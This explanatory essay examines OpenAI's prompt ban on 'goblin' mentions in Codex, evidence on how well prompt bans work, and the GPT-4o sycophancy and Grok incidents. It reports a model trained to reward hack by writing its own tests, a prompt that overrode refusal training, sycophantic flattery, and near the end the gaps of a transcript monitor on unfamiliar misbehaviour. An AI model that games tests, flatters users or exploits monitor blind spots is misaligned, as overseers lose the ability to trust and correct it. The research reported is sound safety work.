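The command uses `model_instructions_file`, an ordinary Codex setting. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists it as a way to override the built-in base instructions with a file, and leaves it unset by default. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* also lists `developer_instructions`, which adds text to a session without replacing anything. A user could add an instruction there to allow goblins, but the ban would still be in the prompt, so the model would receive two conflicting instructions. The command avoids this conflict by replacing the base instructions.

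OpenAI's command removes the ban for one session, and the ban returns the next time the user starts Codex normally. To keep it out, the user can save the edited prompt somewhere permanent and enter its location in Codex's configuration file. A project can also have its own configuration file. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that if several files set the same option, Codex uses the one closest to the folder in which the user is working. A team could therefore lift the ban in just one project. Codex ignores a project's file until the user marks the project as trusted, which is sensible because the file can replace the model's entire instructions.

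A permanent copy of the prompt goes out of date because OpenAI revises its prompts after a model's release. In July 2026, for instance, the OpenAI developer sayan-oai prepared an update, *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, with new instructions for GPT-5.6 because the stable version of Codex still contained the old ones. A user with a saved copy would miss a revision like that. Running OpenAI's command each time instead reduces the problem, since it starts from the prompt Codex saved most recently.

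Codex's source code contains a much sterner warning than the documentation does. A comment in the code change that gave the setting its present name strongly discourages people from using it, because departing from the approved instructions "will likely degrade model performance". OpenAI then published a command that departs from them. The warning applies less to that command, which removes two lines unrelated to programming, than to a new prompt written from scratch, which omits thousands of words about how to search files, edit code and report results. It also applies better to a permanent copy of the instructions that has missed several revisions.

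For some users, though, the command changes more than two lines. It copies the complete prompt, which includes the playful description, instead of the template with the gap. Someone who had chosen the pragmatic style would get a prompt that describes a vivid inner life and no longer bans mentioning goblins. If more creatures then appeared, the missing ban might be only part of the reason. A fair comparison would remove the ban from the pragmatic prompt without changing the style, which means editing the file by hand.

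## Tests of how well a prompt ban holds

OpenAI has given no figures on creature mentions in Codex, so most of the evidence on whether a prompt ban works comes from other models and other habits.

### How an instruction competes with a habit

A model's probabilities for the next word come from a score that it gives each candidate, and a ban shifts those scores without touching the weights. Suppose it lowers the score of "goblin" by an amount $c$. The odds of the word then become

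$$\text{odds}_{\text{with ban}} = e^{-c} \times \text{odds}_{\text{without ban}}$$

If $c$ is 3, the odds fall by a factor of about 20. A word's chance of coming next falls from 2% to 0.1%, or from 50% to about 5%, but a word that had a 90% chance still has a 31% chance. In this simple picture, the same instruction nearly eliminates a mild habit but only weakens a strong one.

Real instructions don't subtract a fixed amount. How much they subtract, and whether they sometimes add, is what the experiments measure.

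### Forbidding what training taught

The cleanest test is to train a habit into a model deliberately and then forbid it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* does this with a more serious habit than mentioning goblins, which is accepting harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept them, using no system prompt, and then added a safety prompt telling it to refuse anything that would meaningfully help someone do harm.

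| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt to accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 100.0% | 26.2% | 100.0% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests that the model accepted. The safety prompt removed about three quarters of the trained behaviour. Before the fine-tuning, the same model had refused every request under the same prompt, so the remaining 26.2% isn't a failure to recognise harm. The top row tests the opposite direction. Qwen's developers had trained the model to refuse, and an order to accept everything overcame that training about three quarters of the time.

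A prompt ban was much less effective in a second experiment in the paper. The researchers gave the model that had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test function this instruction: "Do not resort to reward hacking", a researchers' term for this kind of cheating. The model cheated on 53.6% of the problems, compared with 54.7% under a plain helpful-assistant prompt with the same formatting instructions. Both figures are averages of three training runs that differed by several points, so the ban made no measurable difference.

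The paper doesn't explain why one prohibition worked fairly well and the other not at all. Perhaps a small model can easily tell whether a request is harmful but doesn't connect the phrase "reward hacking" with the function it is about to write. If so, the creature ban should work better than the cheating ban, because it names the words it forbids.

The researchers tested OpenAI's ban on their small goblin-trained models, using it word for word as the entire system prompt. They also tested a version of the "vivid inner life" passage from Codex's personality description. The paper's tables report both results only as part of an average over all the prompts except the training one. For Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant", that average was 39.4%, and the ban was one of 17 prompts in it. If the ban had eliminated goblins, the other 16 would average about 42%. If it had done nothing,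 they would average about 39%. Both are plausible, so the average doesn't show whether the ban worked. The researchers have promised to release their code, and anyone with it could run the missing comparison with little compute.

### "Do not use em dashes"

The nearest published equivalent to the goblin ban concerns punctuation. Many models overuse the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, and this too is a habit of style that training strengthened in some models. (Codex's prompt forbids em dashes as well, according to an Ars Technica passage that TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* quotes.) Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked four models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under three sets of instructions. The first set no limits on style. The second ruled out markdown, the codes that produce headings, bullet points and bold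 text. The third added "Do not use em dashes". These are the em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show the effect of the ban alone. It cut GPT-4.1's dashes by 53% and DeepSeek V3's by 67%, but GPT-4.1 still used about four per essay. GPT-5.4's perfect result is weak evidence that the ban works, because without the ban the model used only 0.15 dashes per 1,000 words, or one or two in the whole set of essays.

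Without restrictions, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used dashes at nearly the same rate. Claude almost stopped when the instructions mentioned only markdown, while DeepSeek kept using some even under an explicit ban on dashes. So how often a habit appears doesn't determine how well a prompt can suppress it. Freeburg thinks the difference reflects how deeply each company's training embedded the habit. It could equally reflect how well each model follows instructions of any kind, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

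The ban also worked less well on GPT-4.1 in longer pieces. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on three topics, the model used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 with the ban, or about 65 dashes in 9,331 words. Claude again used none.

Goblins are easier to ban than dashes in one respect, because far fewer sentences have a place for them. GPT-5.5 is also much newer than GPT-4.1, and nobody has published the same test on it. Evidence of this kind generally lags behind the models. Wu and colleagues, whose review of verbal tics runs to October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

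In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) write that telling a model to avoid a list of words has "limited efficacy" and may backfire, but they don't measure this. Their own method, which trains the model to avoid the words, removed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns from one open model.

### When naming a word makes it likelier

The worry that a ban could backfire comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. A prompt ban has to mention what it forbids, and language models tend to reuse words from their recent input.

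Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested prompt bans on a larger scale than the other studies here. He collected 2,500 questions and unfinished sentences, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Some came from existing collections of idioms and facts, and a language model wrote others. He first measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give that answer, then added "Do not use the word" followed by the answer and sampled 16 replies to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

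| Probability of the word without the ban | Replies that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5.4% |
| 20–40% | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 43.9% |

The top end of the scale fits the simple picture of a ban that subtracts from a word's score. The bottom end doesn't. A curve that Rana fitted to all the replies puts the chance of a violation at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

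where $P_0$ is the word's probability without the ban. At $P_0 = 0$ this gives 5%. Taken literally, a model would use a forbidden word in one reply out of 20 even if it would never have thought of the word otherwise.

In 942 of the 1,004 questions in his lowest group, the ban held when the model gave its single most likely reply, and the word's probability fell by an average of 0.02. In the other 62, the ban failed and the probability rose by an average of 0.41. Averaged over all 1,004 questions, these figures imply that the ban slightly increased the probability of words the model was unlikely to use anyway.

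Much of the effect may come from the quiz format, so it may be less of a concern for "goblin", even though that word is unlikely in nearly every sentence GPT-5.5 writes. One of Rana's items is a surreal sentence about a "dungeon compiler" with a word missing, and the expected answer is "where", which few models would guess. An instruction not to say "where" gives the answer away, and a model told to reply with exactly one word has few other options. When a user asks Codex to fix a build script, there is no missing word for the ban to reveal, and the model has many other ways to finish its sentence.

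Across all the questions, this kind of priming was the less common way to fail. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining third it changed little.

Rana also looked for the point in the model that determines whether the ban holds. Qwen processes text in 28 successive layers, and successes and failures differed only in the last six. There, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score, while the attention components, which carry information over from earlier text, lowered it slightly. For likely words, the push towards the word in the final layer added 12.4 points to its score in failures and 9.7 in successes. When he replaced the final layer's activity with activity recorded without the ban, the forbidden word's probability rose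 by 38 percentage points in the successes. So the ban was acting in the final layer, after a preference for the word had already formed.

Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming Paris, though he didn't test whether this works better. OpenAI's ban does both, naming six creatures and then ruling out all others. If he is right, "animals or creatures" alone might have been safer wording.

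Other studies give less reason to expect a rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) introduced a set of 5,000 prompts that forbid a concept and then add distracting text of various kinds and lengths. The strength and duration of the rebound varied with the model's family and size. The paper also cites earlier work on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, which found a component that lowers the probability of repeating certain words, so some parts of a model may help the ban hold.

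*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to recover than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than one it mentioned without forbidding. If the result carries over to GPT-5.5, the ban keeps some trace of goblins active during every Codex session, including the many in which goblins would not have come up. That trace doesn't mean the model will mention goblins in its answer, and the study found no consistent rebound.

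### Long sessions

Most of these tests use a single question and answer, but a Codex session can involve dozens of exchanges, with the ban at the beginning.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. In the simplest version, the user's first message set one rule for every later answer, such as avoiding all pronouns. On average, the share of answers that followed the rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. The average fall was 38% with three rules set at the start, and 63% when the user introduced the rules one at a time. This matters for Codex because its prompt contains thousands of words of instructions besides the ban.

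Canaverde and colleagues used another model to judge the answers, and in a check it wrongly marked 11.5% of obedient answers as violations. That error would lower all the scores but wouldn't produce a decline over time. A replacement rule brought obedience back to about its original level, which suggests that the models could still follow rules late in a conversation but followed older ones less often.

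Smaller tests mostly gave similar results. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering a model's style, found that an instruction given once at the start of a conversation had lost almost all its effect by the tenth request. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. They proposed that this happens because the system prompt becomes a smaller and smaller part of the text the model has to attend to.

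Fading isn't inevitable, however. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 obeyed its constraints for all four turns of a conversation designed to weaken them. Llama-3.1-8B broke a word limit on the second and third turns, then recovered when the researchers repeated the rules. OpenAI could similarly have Codex repeat the ban partway through a long session. The ban now appears twice in the prompt, but both copies are at the start, so their effect would fade at the same time.

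Lapses in a goblin ban are harder to notice than lapses in these rules. A rule against pronouns constrains every sentence, so any lapse shows. But if GPT-5.5 would have mentioned a goblin in only one message out of 50 without the ban, the ban could stop working for ten messages and most users would still see no goblins.

### Goblins with and without the Codex prompt

Only one published test, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, used the Codex prompt itself on OpenAI's models. It sent short questions to five GPT models through the API, ten times each with no system prompt and ten times with the whole Codex prompt, including the ban. The table shows how many of the ten answers chose or approved of goblins, first without the prompt and then with it.

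| Question | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite word of the form "g…n": "goblin" | 8 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A creature beginning with G: "goblin" | 5 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Are goblins good or bad: "good" | 0 → 1 | 2 → 10 | 0 → 10 |

The fall from eight to zero in the first row would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, but the ban may not have caused it. The Codex prompt also changed answers that had nothing to do with creatures. GPT-5.5 gave "garden" as its favourite word nine times out of ten without the prompt and "gumption" seven times out of ten with it. The ban doesn't explain that change, so some other part of the prompt must have affected the model's choice of words, and that part could also have removed GPT-5.2's goblins.

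In the second row, GPT-5.4 named a goblin three times with the prompt that forbids goblins and never without it. The ban may have primed the model to mention them, but a difference of three in ten is small enough to be chance. The question is also a poor test of the ban. It asks for a creature, which makes a goblin relevant and therefore allowed, and it ends with an instruction to ignore the system prompt because "you know what to write". The ban's list of creatures begins with goblins, so that instruction might well lead the model to name one.

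The last row has the strangest result. GPT-5.5 called goblins bad in all ten answers without the prompt and good in all ten with it. GPT-5.4 shifted nearly as far. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mostly or always said "good" without the prompt, and always did with it. Chance can't explain GPT-5.5's complete reversal, and it is hard to see how a ban on mentioning goblins would make a model describe them more favourably. The prompt's description of Codex as playful and curious seems a likelier cause, though this is a guess.

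The fourth question, about fantasy and adventure, drew almost no goblin mentions for the prompt to suppress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each produced one without the prompt and none with it.

None of this isolates the ban's effect, because the author switched on more than 3,500 words of instructions at once. A proper test needs a third condition, the Codex prompt with only the two lines about creatures removed. OpenAI's published command produces that text. The test would also need many more samples, as well as tasks on which GPT-5.5 does mention goblins, since it never mentioned one unprompted here. If the ban reduced goblins from one message in 50 to one in 500, a researcher would need about 500 messages in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

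OpenAI had not yet published its explanation when the author took the absence of goblins as evidence that training was not the cause. A reader later posted a link to the explanation under the article.

### Arena's traffic and a presentation full of goblins

Arena counted creature words in traffic without the ban, where GPT-5.5 can "run free", according to an Arena post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Measuring the ban's effect would also require the same count for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Even then, the two groups of users would differ, because people on Arena are often trying out models while people in Codex are mostly writing software.

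In May 2026, after OpenAI had announced its fixes, a writer for TidBITS, an Apple news site, found mentions of goblins throughout a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. The article lists eight examples, including a warning about a "filesystem goblin" and a description of converting PowerPoint to Keynote as "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

OpenAI has only described adding the ban to Codex. Unless ChatGPT had one too, its goblins didn't evade a ban, although the article's headline describes them as evading OpenAI's fixes. The anecdote does illustrate how a conversation can reinforce a habit. One of the later examples refers back to "the same file-format goblin we ran into with Keynote". By then the earlier goblins were part of the text the model was reading, and each one made another more likely. A ban at the start of such a conversation would have to counteract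 both the model's training and the goblins already in the conversation.

The writer responded by adding a ban of their own. Their custom instructions, which already asked for a direct, factual style without filler, now end with "And don't mention goblins!" The article doesn't report whether it worked.

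## Prompt patches and training fixes compared

A year before the goblin ban, OpenAI had used a prompt as a stopgap for a much more serious fault in GPT-4o. About ten weeks after that episode, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repaired its chatbot Grok by removing instructions from its prompt. A prompt change could fix much more in Grok because the fault was at least mostly in the prompt, whereas GPT-4o's was in the weights.

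### GPT-4o: a new prompt, then an old model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists worse effects, such as fuelling people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's staff watched the reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so changing the prompt even a day earlier was worthwhile.

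*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording of both prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote. This made the prompt look like the cause, but OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes wasn't responsible. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt since long before the problem began.

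OpenAI attributed the flattery to a problem in training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sunday's prompt could therefore reduce the flattery but not remove it.

OpenAI restored the old model by going back to weights it already had, which was neither a prompt patch nor a training fix. A company can do this only if it has an earlier version without the fault, and OpenAI had no obvious candidate for the goblins. If it had replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, users would have lost everything the newer model did better and still seen some goblins.

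### Grok: a fault in the instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to the software around the model restored a set of old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

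To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Because of the second instruction, Grok gave extremist replies in extremist threads. xAI removed the old code, and late on Friday 11 July it apologised and said it was publishing the new prompt.

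At first it wasn't clear that a prompt change would be enough. xAI's initial statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), mentioned a block on hate speech and updates to the model's training. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected an early release of the next model, Grok 4. She expected the fix to require retraining and called prompt changes "Band-Aids". If xAI's later account is right, the main fix was changing the instructions.

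A simple sum illustrates the difference between the two cases. Let the log-odds of a bad answer be $w + p$, where $w$ comes from the weights and $p$ from the prompt. If the bad answer normally appears once in 1,000 replies and a change adds 3 to the total, the odds rise about 20-fold and the answer appears in about 2% of replies.

If a new instruction added the 3, deleting that instruction brings the rate back to one in 1,000. If training added the 3, the company can get the same rate by writing a counter-instruction worth −3, but anyone who uses the model without that counter-instruction still gets 2%.

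In real models the effects don't simply add up, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model that receives it. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to the fuller wording of its statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). That may be true of what changed on the night of 7 July, but none of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, so the material must have come from the model's training and the posts it was answering.

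Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that training probably played a part. Czopek also reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line is not one of the three xAI blamed, and its role in the episode remains unclear. Removing the instructions could return Grok to its earlier behaviour, but it couldn't make the model less susceptible to similar instructions in future.

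The goblin habit came from both prompting and training. The model mentioned goblins far more often with the Nerdy prompt than with ordinary prompts, and OpenAI could remove that cause by retiring the personality. In Codex, the habit was in the model's weights, so OpenAI's prompt ban resembled the Sunday-night prompt for GPT-4o.

### What each correction costs

| | Prompt patch | Return to an earlier model | Training fix |
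|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | About a day for GPT-4o | Weeks or months |
| Cost | A little on every request | The newer model's improvements | Staff time and computing, once |
| Reach | Products that use the prompt | Products moved back to the old model | Every product that uses the new model |
| To undo it | Delete the text | Release the newer model again | Retrain, or go back to saved weights |
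| Side effects | Can block legitimate answers | Brings back old faults | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Outsiders can see | The wording, if the prompt is public | Which model they are using, if the company tells them | Only changes in the answers |

The goblin ban is cheap to run. Its two copies in the GPT-5.5 prompt total 50 words, or roughly 70 tokens, the word fragments by which OpenAI charges. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the input price for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, as $5 per million tokens. At that price, the ban would add about $350 per million requests, before any discount for text stored from earlier requests.

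The downside of prompt patches grows as a company adds more of them. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores in a sample of the company's own coding tests by roughly 10–15%, while cutting total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to test changes on their own tasks. The figures come from removing repetition and unnecessary examples from whole prompts, so they don't measure the harm done by one line about goblins. Still, the guide recommends stating each instruction once, and the GPT-5.5 prompt contains the ban twice.

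Side effects may also get worse as models follow instructions more closely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors and more sensitive to the contents of instruction files. That should make a prompt ban more reliable, but a badly worded one more harmful. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher warns that very specific guidance can now hinder a model it would once have helped, and that a rule written for one model may overconstrain another. For example, the goblin ban allows only a narrow exception, so a model that follows it more strictly could avoid mentioning a zombie process that GPT-5.5 would have named.

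Training fixes have side effects that are harder to foresee. The GPT-4o update was meant to improve the model, partly by making better use of user feedback. OpenAI had tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial. A goblin fix would also be one of many changes in a new model, so OpenAI would have to test the finished model as well as the fix.

A prompt is also much easier for outsiders to inspect than a training change. People learned of the goblin ban because Codex is open source, and they could read the GPT-4o prompts only because someone had extracted them. They have to take OpenAI's word that it removed the Nerdy reward, and the company hasn't said when it did so. They can still measure the results if they can get enough answers from the models.

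### The habit after GPT-5.5

GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI reported that it had removed the reward and filtered the data. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) dates that model's first release to 3 September. These models should be the first real test of the training fixes, because GPT-5.5 started training too early to benefit fully. But OpenAI hasn't explained how much the new models inherit from GPT-5.5, and removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

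OpenAI hasn't published a goblin count for either model. Its chart of live traffic ends with GPT-5.5, as do Arena's chart and the small test in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Nobody else appears to have published a count for a later model.

OpenAI's system cards are unlikely to mention a model's favourite word, because they report on the safety of new models. In the card for GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reports that the model is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely does so.

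Codex's instructions are a less direct source. Vaughan reports that Codex has had new instructions for the GPT-5.6 models since version 0.144.6 and calls them lean, but doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 don't mention the ban. Codex users can check a newer model's instructions by running the first part of OpenAI's goblin command with that model's name and searching the output for "goblins".

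The presence or absence of the ban in a Codex prompt wouldn't prove whether the model still had the goblin habit. Companies leave old text in prompts, and Grok's trouble began with instructions that xAI had already discarded. OpenAI was also shortening its prompts, so it could have cut the ban for that reason alone. It advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time, repeat their tests, and keep style guidance that corrects "a measured gap". But a test that only checks whether code works wouldn't detect new mentions of goblins, so OpenAI could remove the ban even if the habit remained.

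Suppose OpenAI would drop the ban nine times out of ten if the habit were gone, and six times out of ten if it weren't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise their confidence that the habit had gone from 50% to 60% on finding no ban. (The proportions are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would settle the matter.)

The GPT-6 guide offers a better hint. In it, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and provides a prompt to reduce jargon and stock phrases. The prompt forbids "delve", "leverage", "genuinely" and several other expressions, but doesn't mention any creatures. OpenAI would probably have included goblins if they were still among the model's most noticeable habits. But a goblin metaphor isn't quite jargon or a stock phrase, so its absence isn't strong evidence.

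The same prompt forbids invented labels such as "exact-head checks". Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 had forbidden "safe-cut", which looks like a similar coinage. The habit of inventing labels seems to have lasted from one model generation to the next, and OpenAI was still recommending a prompt patch for it.

A proper count wouldn't be expensive. If a model mentions goblins in one answer out of 1,000, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent answers is $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 answers. Someone who found no goblins in 3,000 suitable answers from GPT-5.6 could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. At 500 tokens per answer and the $30 per million output tokens that Vaughan gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, the answers would cost about $45. Longer coding sessions would cost more, but the count would have to include them because many of the complaints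 came from those sessions.

A better test than the chart of live traffic would compare how often two models use creature words when answering the same questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a method that could be used for this. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content, the company took conversations representative of recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. Counting creature words in such answers would avoid much of the uncertainty in the safety estimates, since a computer can find the word "goblin" without judging whether an answer is harmful.

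### The charge that the fix was superficial

On LessWrong, one commenter called OpenAI's fix fairly superficial and described its reinforcement learning as a poorly understood mess. The commenter argued that an artificial superintelligence, one far more capable than people, would not let its developers reverse a fault like this. Another reader replied that OpenAI might still learn the lesson later, with the goblins among the cases it remembered. OpenAI was much more optimistic, concluding that it now had tools to fix behaviour problems "at their root".

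"Superficial" is a fair description of the Codex ban, which OpenAI itself presented only as a way to mitigate the problem. The changes to the reward and the data are less superficial because they address what OpenAI identified as the causes, but they target only this habit. OpenAI hasn't announced a general safeguard against styles spreading between prompts, or said it will stop reusing its models' answers as training examples. A reward for some other style could spread a different word in the same way, so on the published record the criticism is at least half right.

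OpenAI diagnosed the training problem behind the goblins better than the one behind the GPT-4o episode. In May 2025, it could offer only an early assessment of GPT-4o, in which several changes "may have played a part". A year later, it could trace the goblins to one reward signal, though it had no experiment to confirm the cause.

The reward doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, since it can only reinforce something the model already produces. Some readers blamed "research goblin", a nickname that a well-known blogger gave GPT-5 months after people had first noticed the habit. A comment under *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an old Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters a user types. Jokes like this are common in writing about computers, and a model could easily have learned the style from them, though nobody has tested the idea.

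What OpenAI learned from GPT-4o didn't prevent another badly aimed reward. After that episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, but those wouldn't have counted mentions of goblins. It also acknowledged at the time that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle changes in tone or style, which is how it later found the goblin habit.

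OpenAI's claim about fixing problems at their root involves both finding a cause and removing it. The company has published good evidence that it found a cause of the goblin habit. To support the claim that it removed the cause, it would need to show that a model trained after the changes mentions goblins less often, and it has published no such result.

A further objection is that goblins were an easy case. Users can see the word, a simple search can find it, and the model had no reason to hide it. Even so, OpenAI measured a rise in "goblin" after it launched GPT-5.1 but found the link to Nerdy only after releasing GPT-5.4, at least 113 days after the GPT-5.1 launch. A rare or hidden fault could go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI had not found the early figures alarming, though, and would presumably have acted faster on something dangerous.

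The GPT-5.5 system card suggests how much harder unfamiliar faults are to catch. OpenAI uses a monitor to read its coding agents' transcripts and rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its attempts. To simulate an unforeseen fault, OpenAI removed most or all of the description of a known category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly look at ratings of 3 and 4, so they could miss many of the others. OpenAI was working on ways to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for them.

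People can also notice a problem and be overruled. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later promised to consider blocking releases over behaviour and personality problems. Employees noticed one such problem, GPT-5.5's goblins, during testing. OpenAI still released the model, with a ban on goblins in Codex's prompt, which was reasonable because it knew the habit was harmless.
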